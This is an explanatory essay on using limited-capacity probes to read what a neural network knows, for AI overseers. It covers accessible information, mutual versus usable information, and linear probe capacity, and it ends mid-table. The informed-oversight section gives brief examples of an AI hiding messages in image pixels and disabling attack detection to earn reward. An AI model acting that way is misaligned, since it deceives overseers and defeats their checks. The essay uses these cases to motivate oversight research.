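# Probes of limited capacity as a test of what a neural network knows

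## What a probe is and what it is meant to tell an overseer

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact off the internal activations of a neural network. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, and the activations at a given point in the network make up its representation of the input at that point. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. In those years researchers mostly wanted to know whether language models carried grammatical facts, such as a word's syntactic category.

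AI safety researchers have since adopted the method to help overseers, meaning whoever judges a model's outputs and decides what to reward or permit. An overseer often needs to find out what the model knows, and asking it may not be enough. One proposal is that a model knows something, in a sense the overseer can use, when a probe of limited capacity can decode it. A probe's capacity is how many different labellings or rules it could fit, given its form, size and training.

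### Alice's words and Alice's thoughts

Suppose a company trains a model to predict what Alice will say next, by comparing its predictions with what she actually says. A model that gets very good at this probably represents some of what Alice is thinking, since her thoughts explain much of what she says. The company would also like the model to report those thoughts, but it has no record of them to train on. It could reward reports that sound plausible and are consistent with each other, but a model can earn that reward by working out what the trainers will believe. Later work calls a model that does this a human simulator.

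The case comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who used it in 2020 to divide what a model knows into accessible and inaccessible information. He counted information as accessible if people can check it at least once during training, using other accessible information. He also counted information as accessible through transfer if the simplest model that provides some checkable information provides it too. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day may also predict the next month, though Christiano thought even this kind of transfer was dicey. Information is inaccessible if people can't reach it through checking and transfer, however many times they repeat them.

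Alice's thoughts look inaccessible on this account. The predictor may already do almost all the computation needed to work them out, but it lacks the "last mile", the extra machinery that would turn its internal state into a statement a person can understand. Training on her words does not build this machinery.

A model asked for the weight of Neptune will produce a number, even if transfer has failed. Christiano's view was that the weight counts as accessible only if the model has transferred to reporting it correctly, or at least to giving answers that are real evidence about it. This fixes the definition, but an overseer who can't check the number still can't tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one. For probing, it is enough to define accessible information simply as what a model knows that its overseer can in fact get out of it.

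The gap matters because an overseer who knows less than the model will sometimes reward the wrong thing. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes an overseer who rewards an agent for each action. The rewards give the agent the right incentives only if she can estimate an action's value as well as the agent can, and being smarter than the agent doesn't guarantee that. For example, an agent might solve a Sudoku puzzle and show her only part of the solution. She can find solutions herself, but most of them won't match that part, so she can't tell whether it belongs to any full solution. Similarly, an agent might draw cat pictures and hide messages in the pixels of some of them. Because she can't detect the messages, she has to give all the pictures the same score.

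Christiano's informed oversight problem is how to ensure that an overseer can figure out everything an agent knows about how good a proposed action is. In his example, a person rewards an AI whenever nobody appears to have attacked their computers. The AI can earn that reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack.

An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, but as Arbital points out, she then has to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. She needs much less to use a probe: access to the activations, a question with a fixed set of answers, and some examples for which she already has the answer. She doesn't need to know how the network computes anything. If the probe works, it turns the activations into an answer she can use. The difficulty is getting the examples, because she has none for Alice's thoughts.

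### From labelled sentences to a held-out score

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers updates these vectors in turn, and the last layer predicts the next token. Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The vectors that the layers produce, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

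Training a probe leaves the network's weights frozen, so only the probe learns. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f_l(x)* is its representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a guess at some property *z*, which *f* may not have been trained to predict.

Take truth as the property. A researcher writes a few thousand short statements, "Copper conducts electricity" and "The Danube flows through Spain" among them, and labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false. She runs every statement through the model and saves the vector *h* that one chosen layer produces at the final token. She sets aside a fifth of these pairs of vector and label. On the rest she fits a linear probe, which computes

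p = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* to make the cross-entropy as small as possible. For a statement with label *z* that is −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p), averaged over the training statements. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing.

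Then she runs the probe on the held-out fifth and counts how often it is right. She judges the probe by this score rather than its training score, because a probe can fit its training labels perfectly by picking up accidental patterns in those particular sentences.

Bürger and colleagues did roughly this in 2024, with some extra processing of the activations. Their classifier used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and told true statements from false ones in 94% of test cases, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

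*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes an experiment much closer to Alice. The researchers gave short stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, another small model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. After the story comes a statement, for instance that the pitcher contains oat milk. The researchers labelled each statement by whether it is true in the story and whether Noor believes it. They then fitted a separate linear probe to every attention head, a component that moves information between token positions.

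Probes on many heads predicted what was true with good accuracy. Probes for what Noor believed did no better than guessing on most heads, but a group in the middle layers passed 80% accuracy on validation stories.

The model's own answers were much worse. When Zhu and colleagues asked it what such characters believed, with two options to choose from, it was right 95% of the time if the belief matched the facts and 33% if it didn't. The probes suggest that the model has some of the information needed to keep track of a mistaken belief, but an overseer with only its answers would conclude that it can't keep track of one. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the model answered without any.

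*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later reported similar results in multimodal models, where linear probes decoded a character's beliefs. A follow-up across several model families found that these belief representations improve with model size but, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), change when the prompt is reworded in ways that should make no difference. Representations of what is actually true in the story were fairly stable.

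### A candidate definition and its five choices

These experiments suggest a definition that an overseer could apply:

> A model accessibly knows the answer to a class of questions if a probe from class C, trained on n labelled examples from layer L, beats a stated baseline on new examples.

This test can be run in practice, but whoever runs it chooses C, n, L, the labels and the baseline, and changing any of them can change the answer from yes to no. Belinkov similarly writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the original model and the datasets used for both, so the score doesn't depend on the model alone.

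Whether a head passes the test can depend on C, the class of probes allowed, as the example of Noor's milk shows. Her belief about the pitcher matches the facts if she saw the swap and is the reverse of them if she didn't. Suppose a head separately carries whether the statement is true and whether Noor was looking, but doesn't combine them. No weighted sum of the two gets all four cases right, and a linear probe fitted by cross-entropy to a balanced set of stories would end up at chance. An MLP probe, which has one or more hidden layers and can compute nonlinear functions, could combine them and score close to 100%. Results can also differ between probes of the same form, since *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the optimiser and the starting values used in training affect what a probe finds.

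The number of examples has a similar effect. Twenty stories may be too few for the probe to find a direction that exists in the network, while a hundred thousand may be enough for an expressive probe to learn for itself how seeing and believing are related. An overseer who has to pay for every label will in any case care how well a probe works with few examples.

Probes on the initial layers did poorly even on the facts of Zhu and colleagues' stories, and probes on the middle layers did best. A researcher who tried only the first few layers would have reported that the model knew nothing. Trying every attention head can instead overstate what the model knows, because Mistral-7B has 1,024 of them and the best of 1,024 validation scores will be partly due to chance. The good heads were clustered in the middle layers, which suggests that their scores weren't pure luck, but the clean way to remove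 the bias is to pick the head on one set of stories and score it on another.

Labels can also mislead in less obvious ways. Labelling Noor's stories by what is true will produce different verdicts from the same activations than labelling them by what she believes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts a further problem that Levinstein and Herrmann raised in 2024, which is that one can seldom know whether a probe has picked up the intended property or another that happened to be correlated with it in the training set. If the true statements in a dataset are also the more familiar ones, a high score may reflect familiarity.

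A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. It looks high if half the labels are "true", but if 85% of them are, a rule that always answers "true" scores 85 without using any activations. A harder baseline to beat is the random-network baseline, the same probe's score on a network whose weights were never trained. Several of the studies Belinkov reviews found that probes can decode a good deal from such networks, so some of the 87.8 may not come from anything the model learned. Other researchers compare the score with a high reference point, either human performance or the performance of a model built specially for the task.

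### Present, easy to read, used

People who report a successful probe may mean that the information is present in the activations, that it is easy to read from them, or that the model uses it. Belinkov found papers that used the terms "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation, often without defining them precisely.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. Researchers usually measure presence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, regardless of how much computation it takes to extract the information. A high probe score on held-out data is evidence that the information is present, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is absent, because the probe may have been too simple to extract it. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing.

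Limiting a probe's capacity helps test whether information is easy to read from the network. *Representation in large language models* compares the problem to a scavenger hunt. If someone cleverer than me can follow the clues, I may still be unable to, but if a child can follow them, then surely I can too. The paper therefore recommends looking for the smallest probes that succeed, since the rest of the network could use whatever a very simple probe can decode. An overseer has a slightly different reason to prefer a simple probe, which is that she wants the answer to come from the network's representations rather than from the probe's own computation.

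*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy tells us whether information is available for a network to use, but not whether the network actually uses it. Activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations while the model answered questions about mistaken beliefs, which it had answered correctly 33% of the time. Shifting them along the direction of the probe for the character's belief gave 30%. Another probe predicted both what the character believed and what was true. Its direction for "believed by the character but false in fact" raised the score to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% on stories without a mistaken belief. So a probe could decode the character's belief well above chance even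 though shifting activations along its direction didn't improve the model's answers.

How much of this an overseer needs depends on what she wants. If she wants an alarm that tells her when to look more closely, it may be enough that the information is easy to read from the model, and Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage. They object to using probe results to judge a model's alignment or safety. If she wants to say that the model itself believes something, she needs an argument that it has the belief independently of the probe. Christiano met the same difficulty in *Towards formalizing universality*, which considers how to ascribe beliefs to an arbitrary computation. He thinks there are many reasonable ways to do this and no single right one. Intuitively, a way is reasonable if the ascription doesn't do the "hard work" itself.

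A strong probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Limiting the probe's capacity is an attempt to prevent this, but a weak probe misses things that the model knows.

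## Why a probe without limits cannot test what a model knows

One response to this dilemma is to stop limiting the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers measuring how much a network's activations reveal about a property should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. This is right if "reveal" refers to mutual information. But the same reasoning implies that the activations reveal exactly as much as the input text does, so an overseer can't find out what the network knows by measuring mutual information.

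### Information in bits

Call the property *T* and the activations *R*. The entropy of *T* measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing anything else:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values of *T*. If half the statements in a dataset are true, the truth label has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% are true, it has 0.47 bits, because the label is easier to guess.

Conditional entropy, H(T | R), is the uncertainty that remains on average after seeing the activations. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

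I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Suppose two labels are equally common, and that seeing the activations always makes one of them 90% likely. Then 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability *p* of each label given each activation vector. A probe supplies its own estimate *q* of that probability. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q over the examples, has two parts:

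H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the KL divergence, is the number of extra bits it costs to predict with *q* when the truth is *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The cross-entropy therefore can't understate the remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In the example, a linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.7 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.3 bits about the label, and an MLP probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits shows that they hold at least 0.5 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the MLP probe's is closer to the true value of 0.53 bits. Apart from luck on a small test set, no probe can give a bound above the true value, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy always gives the best estimate. On this view, choosing a simpler probe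 only makes the estimate worse.

### Why the activations hold exactly what the input holds

Pimentel and colleagues then showed that the true value of the mutual information follows from what the input already contains:

1. Activations are a deterministic function of the input.
2. Distinct inputs almost never share activations.
3. Processing cannot add information.
4. So the activations hold exactly as much information about any property as the input does.

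A network with frozen weights is deterministic, since it computes the same vectors each time it reads the same text. By the data-processing inequality, processing *X* can't add information about *T*: I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X) for any function *f*. Anyone who has *X* can compute *f(X)*, so they have at least as much information about *T* as someone who has only *f(X)*.

Processing cannot add information, so a network's activations hold at most as much information as its input. If no two inputs produce the same activations, some function maps the activations back to the input. Applying that function is also processing, so the input holds at most as much information as the activations. The two amounts are therefore equal.

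The step most open to doubt is the assumption that distinct inputs have distinct activations. Pimentel and colleagues made it because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share a vector. This argument makes the assumption plausible without proving it, which was enough for their study of BERT, an older Google language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved the claim for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current large language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025).

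In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights that give the two prompts different final vectors, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of falling in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

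They also looked for collisions in six models, using 100,000 prompts and about 5 billion pairs, and found none. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the activations match. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits, so the premise seems safe enough for ordinary use.

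This conclusion is hard to accept, though. Each story about Noor's milk determines what she believes, so if a network gives each story different activations, those activations determine it too. The sentence "Copper conducts electricity" is either true or false, so activations that identify the sentence leave no uncertainty about its truth, because some function maps them to the right answer. The same is true of statements whose truth nobody has worked out yet. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers the random starting weights, so mutual information would be the same for a trained model and for the random-network baseline.

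*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. If mutual information were the test of knowledge, an overseer would gain nothing by looking inside the model and could use those probabilities, or simply the prompt, instead.

### A network that holds a ciphertext

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encrypted messages to show that mutual information ignores limits on computation. Suppose a network receives messages encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key cipher, and copies each one into its activations unchanged. An overseer who has the public key wants to know whether a message orders an attack.

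The ciphertext determines its plaintext, so if the plaintext reveals whether there will be an attack, H(T | R) is zero and the mutual information is as high as it can be. A probe with unlimited computing power would break the cipher and get every message right. But few people would say that the network knows about the attack, because it has done nothing with the message. The overseer would find it just as hard to get the answer from the activations as from the intercepted message.

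Suppose another network decrypts each message and stores the answer as a single number, 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could read it with a few labelled examples. An overseer needs a test that distinguishes this network from the one that copied the ciphertext, but mutual information can't do this because it is the same for both.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a representation that assigns each sentence a unique integer. The integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but is much less useful. They accept the mathematics and conclude that the goal of probing isn't to estimate mutual information.

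Pimentel and colleagues are closer to this position than their advice about big probes suggests. They wrote that perfect probes would teach us about language and nothing about the representations, and they urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, though they didn't attempt it themselves. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the preference for simple probes as disputed, and treats the amount of information and the ease of extracting it as different objects of study. An overseer mostly cares about ease of extraction, because she already has the input.

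### Control functions and the experiments on eleven languages

Activations can't hold more than the input, but they can hold more than a part of it. Pimentel and colleagues used this to build a baseline. A control function *c* takes the activations and throws some of their information away. Theirs maps a word's vector back to the word itself and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, which is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost along the way:

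G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The word "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love", so the word alone doesn't determine its part of speech. The gain measures how much the rest of the sentence adds. To estimate it, one trains a probe on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, then subtracts the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. The estimate can be negative even though the true gain can't, because each probe has its own KL error and the errors needn't cancel.

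Pimentel and colleagues ran this comparison on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. They used strong probes, in keeping with their argument. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different sizes and settings, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. Their main control was fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. They tested part of speech and dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. "Love", for example, is the subject in the first sentence above and the object in the second.

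| Language | Gain on part of speech, bits (share of H(T)) | Gain on dependency labels, bits (share of H(T)) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| English | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Marathi | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Urdu | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Czech | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Telugu | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Indonesian | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
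| Basque | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Finnish | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Tamil | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

BERT beat the control on part of speech in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues took this to mean that most words aren't very ambiguous, so part of speech is a poor test of what a network gets from context. They attributed the negative values to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. That is surely right, but it's awkward for anyone who hopes to measure mutual information with a powerful probe, because even the best of 50 MLP probes had errors about as large as the effect it was meant to detect.

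BERT held more information about dependency labels than the fastText control in every language. The largest difference was in English, at 12% of the labels' total entropy, but expressing it as a share of total entropy makes it sound smaller than it is. The English labels have 4.48 bits of entropy. The fastText probe left 1.00 bit unexplained, and the BERT probe left less than half of that, 0.45 bits. Accuracy was 78% with fastText and 91% with BERT.

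Subtracting one probe's score from another's can also mislead when a layer lacks information that the baseline has. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. A probe on that layer will do worse than a probe on the words themselves, so subtraction will give the layer a negative score even though it adds information about the ambiguous words. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give one probe the baseline vector alone and the other the baseline vector together with the layer's activations. They tested linear probes on ELMo, another early language model. Under simple subtraction, the gain on part of speech was 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. When the second probe also had the baseline vector, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers came from information that the baseline already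 had.

### Did the probe just learn the task?

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. Their objection holds if all that matters is mutual information. A probe can't do well on new examples unless the examples' activations differ in ways that correlate with the answer, so a probe that has learned the task also shows that the information is there.

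Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by rearranging the formula for cross-entropy:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The label entropy H(T) doesn't depend on the probe or the network, so a low cross-entropy can reflect either a representation that contains a lot of information about the labels or a probe that has learned to use what little there is. With two balanced labels, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe might then reach a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits by extracting all the information from activations that contain 0.5 bits, or by extracting only 0.5 bits from activations that contain 0.9. The cross-entropy is the same in both cases, and nobody can compute separately how much information the activations contain and how much the probe misses.

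So the network's information and the probe's skill are different quantities. But this doesn't show that a skilled probe can make a representation look richer than it is, since the KL term is never negative. It also doesn't distinguish the two networks in the ciphertext example, because the information term is the same for the network that copied the message and the one that decrypted it. They differ in how much work it takes to reduce the KL term, which the formula doesn't measure.

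Barez and colleagues draw the distinction more usefully, between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that is encoded in it. They also describe a current case that comes close to running the network backwards, in which some researchers train a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. The trained model may implicitly reconstruct the original input and infer its answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is severe and common.

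Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the gain with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which train the same probe on random labels. They showed that if both criteria are measured in cross-entropy and the randomisation is ideal, the errors of the two criteria differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. They then scored more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish by both criteria and reported high agreement, though the rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16. These are about as high as the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but all of them are weak, so the case for equivalence rests mainly on the algebra.

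### Putting limits back

A year after the original paper, its first and last authors, Pimentel and Cotterell, changed the framework in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They say that the earlier analysis covered only the case of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pre-trained network. They replace the perfect probe with a Bayesian agent, a learner that starts with a prior over possible rules and updates it on *N* labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is how much better the agent then predicts new labels with the activations than without them.

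This quantity behaves more like information in the everyday sense. More examples can increase it, and so can processing, since the data-processing inequality no longer holds. It can also be negative, if the activations mislead the agent. It is zero when the agent has no examples, and it reaches ordinary mutual information with unlimited examples if the agent's prior allows for the true rule. For probing, the important property is how fast it rises as the agent gets more examples.

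Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this rise in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, from a single example to a whole dataset. With few examples, BERT and similar models gave negative information about English dependency labels, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors, while fastText gave positive information. On English part of speech, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText as the data grew. This fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so hold the same mutual information with the labels.

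However, the framework limits data but not computation, so an agent whose prior already favoured the decryption rule would need very few examples to read the ciphertext. Pimentel and Cotterell avoid this in practice by using linear and small MLP probes with an uninformative prior over their weights. But this means the choice of prior now restricts what can be extracted, as the choice of probe did before.

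Xu and colleagues restrict the predictor to a family *V*, such as all linear probes, and define H_V(T | R) as the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of *V* can reach. Usable information is then I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), where H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy without the activations. If *V* contains every function, this is mutual information. If *V* contains only ordinary methods for classifying text, a ciphertext has almost no usable information about the attack but its decryption has plenty, so a network that decrypts the text creates usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. Xu and colleagues also prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, which are tighter for simpler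 families. The definition gives an overseer roughly what she wants, provided she can specify *V*.

Researchers who intervene on a network instead of probing it must still choose a limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, change those variables, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation. In their experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple grammatical task, although they couldn't do the task. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but then the method depends on the assumption that networks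 encode information linearly.

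## Linear probes: the case for them, their capacity and what they miss

The commonest choice for the family *V* is all linear probes. A property is linearly decodable from a layer if a linear probe trained on some of that layer's activations predicts the property well on new examples. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define almost the same thing without mentioning training. On their definition, a model represents a property linearly at a given layer if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

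E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

Here *h(x)* is the layer's activation vector for input *x*, *y(x)* is the correct label, and ε is the highest error rate tolerated. The loss, which might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is averaged over inputs from a stated source. The definition only requires that good weights exist. A researcher still has to find them from her examples, so a property can satisfy the definition and still fail her test.

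### Why a weighted sum?

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) asked what all the layers of an image classifier are for, since by the data-processing inequality no layer can have more information about the label than the layer before it. They answered that the layers make the information easier to use, much as decrypting a message does.

The final layer of such a network is a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it to represent the images in a way that lets weighted sums tell the classes apart. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe after each block of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error on validation images was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 62% after the eleventh and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once from one block to the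 next, by one percentage point. Linear decodability therefore improved almost steadily with depth, even though later layers can't contain more information about an image than earlier ones.

Another advantage of linear probes is that their cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so training can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use probes with several layers, partly because those probes lose this property.

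Another argument for linear probes is that they have roughly the same access to a layer's activations as a single neuron in the next layer. Each neuron first takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If a property corresponds to a direction in activation space, a neuron can pick it up with one set of weights, and another neuron can pick up a different combination of properties from the same vector. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that this may be why linear representations arise, though they leave a full explanation to others.

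This argument is limited because the next layer can use some information that no linear probe can decode. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum, and a transformer layer contains a block of neurons that works like a small MLP probe.

Neuroscientists who study vision have a similar idea, that the brain has made information explicit once a linear readout can get it. Together, the responses of the retina's cells contain enough information to tell whether a face is in view, but no weighted sum of them indicates this reliably when the lighting and the angle change. Weighted sums of responses in later visual areas do much better. This comparison makes linear decodability seem natural to measure, but is not evidence about artificial networks.

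### The evidence, and an objection

That evidence comes mostly from work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They list linear representations of film-review sentiment in GPT-2, of the latitude and longitude of places in Llama 2, and of liberal and conservative perspectives in several 7-billion-parameter models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, their linear probes were right 90% to 100% of the time at nearly every depth.

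It is hard to draw an overall conclusion from all this. The hypothesis that networks represent *all* their features linearly has known counterexamples, while the weaker hypothesis that they represent *some* features linearly can't be refuted, because anyone faced with a counterexample can reply that it wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one model, one layer, one property and one source of test inputs. They also complain that many papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method without checking whether it holds for the case they are studying.

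Results can change a lot with the test inputs. With GloVe, an early set of word vectors, adding and subtracting vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", but less than 30% in a larger and more varied test.

Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez objected in 2019 that training does not require most layers to make anything linearly separable. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) likewise say that it may be foolish to expect networks to do this without being trained to. Alain and Bengio conceded much of this point when they wrote that linear separability in the intermediate layers happens "only as a by-product". The gap between what the network is trained to predict and what the probe looks for is wider for language models than it was for ResNet-50. Alain and Bengio probed for the labels that the network was learning to predict,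 whereas a language model learns to predict the next token and an overseer may want to know whether a statement is true.

The proofs that Lee and colleagues review show why training should produce linear structure at the last layer, just before the model chooses a token. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this. For example, one study of truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and three other properties got its best results at layer 15 of 28.

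I think a linear probe will often work for a new property, but there is no guarantee.

### Linear does not mean weak

People often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to learn much on their own. But a linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation vector, and modern networks have long activation vectors. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, shows how much a linear classifier can fit.

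Take *p* points in *N* dimensions and label each one 0 or 1, which can be done in 2^p ways. A linear rule without a constant term fits a labelling if some flat boundary through the origin has all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. Suppose the points are in general position, which means that any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labellings that a linear rule can fit is

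C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Each labelling that the rule could fit before a new point was added can still be fitted with at least one label for that point. Both labels work if a boundary that fits the earlier labels can pass through the new point, since a slight shift either way then puts the point on one side or the other. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension of freedom, so this happens for C(p, N−1) labellings. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula. For three points in two dimensions, it gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings.

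Llama-3-8B has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. With 4,096 examples, the sum in the formula includes every possible term and comes to 2^4095. Doubling it gives 2^4096, so a linear rule can fit every possible labelling. With 8,192 examples, the sum includes half of the possible terms and comes to 2^8190, so a linear rule can fit 2^8191 labellings, which is half of them. The fraction falls sharply around this point, from about 98% for 8,000 examples to about 1% for 8,400.

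A constant term acts like one more dimension, so it makes almost no difference here. Real activations may lie close to a much smaller subspace. A probe would then need enormous weights to exploit the tiny differences between them, and the usual penalties on large weights would discourage that. Still, someone who trains a linear probe on 4,000 statements should expect it to be able to fit any labels, including random ones.

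### What held-out testing repairs

Testing a probe on new examples detects the simplest form of this problem, which is memorisation. A probe that has memorised random labels for 4,000 statements will do no better than guessing on 1,000 new ones.

Cover also asked how many examples it takes before the training data determine the label of a new point. The label is undetermined if two linear boundaries both fit the training data but disagree about the new point. The chance of this is C(p, N−1) / C(p, N) for a labelling picked at random from those a linear rule can fit. In 4,096 dimensions, about 98% of new points are undetermined after 8,192 examples, and about a third after 16,384. Real probes usually do much better with far less data, because examples of the same class tend to cluster and training tends to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Cover deliberately left out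 both effects. So a high score on new examples shows that the activations and the labels share some real regularity.

A linear probe's accuracy on test data doesn't show that the network learned the regularity the probe uses. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had any training. The probes' error on test images fell from 8% when reading the pixels to 2% when reading the output of a few layers with random weights. Random layers produce many new features, and a linear probe can find useful combinations of them.

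Testing a probe on held-out examples does not help if they share the flaws of the training examples, for instance if the true statements in both sets are also the more familiar ones. If the same words appear in both sets, a probe can memorise a label for each word and score well on sentences it has never seen. Control tasks address this problem. A linear probe can also add up thousands of faint clues, none of which the network itself uses as a sign of the property.

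### Four clusters that no line can separate

Despite this capacity, a linear probe can fail on a rule with only four cases, like the one for Noor's belief about the milk. Suppose one activation, *a*, is +1 if a statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and another, *s*, is +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't.

| *a* (statement is true) | *s* (Noor saw the swap) | Does Noor believe the statement? | *a* × *s* |
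|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | No | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | No | −1 |
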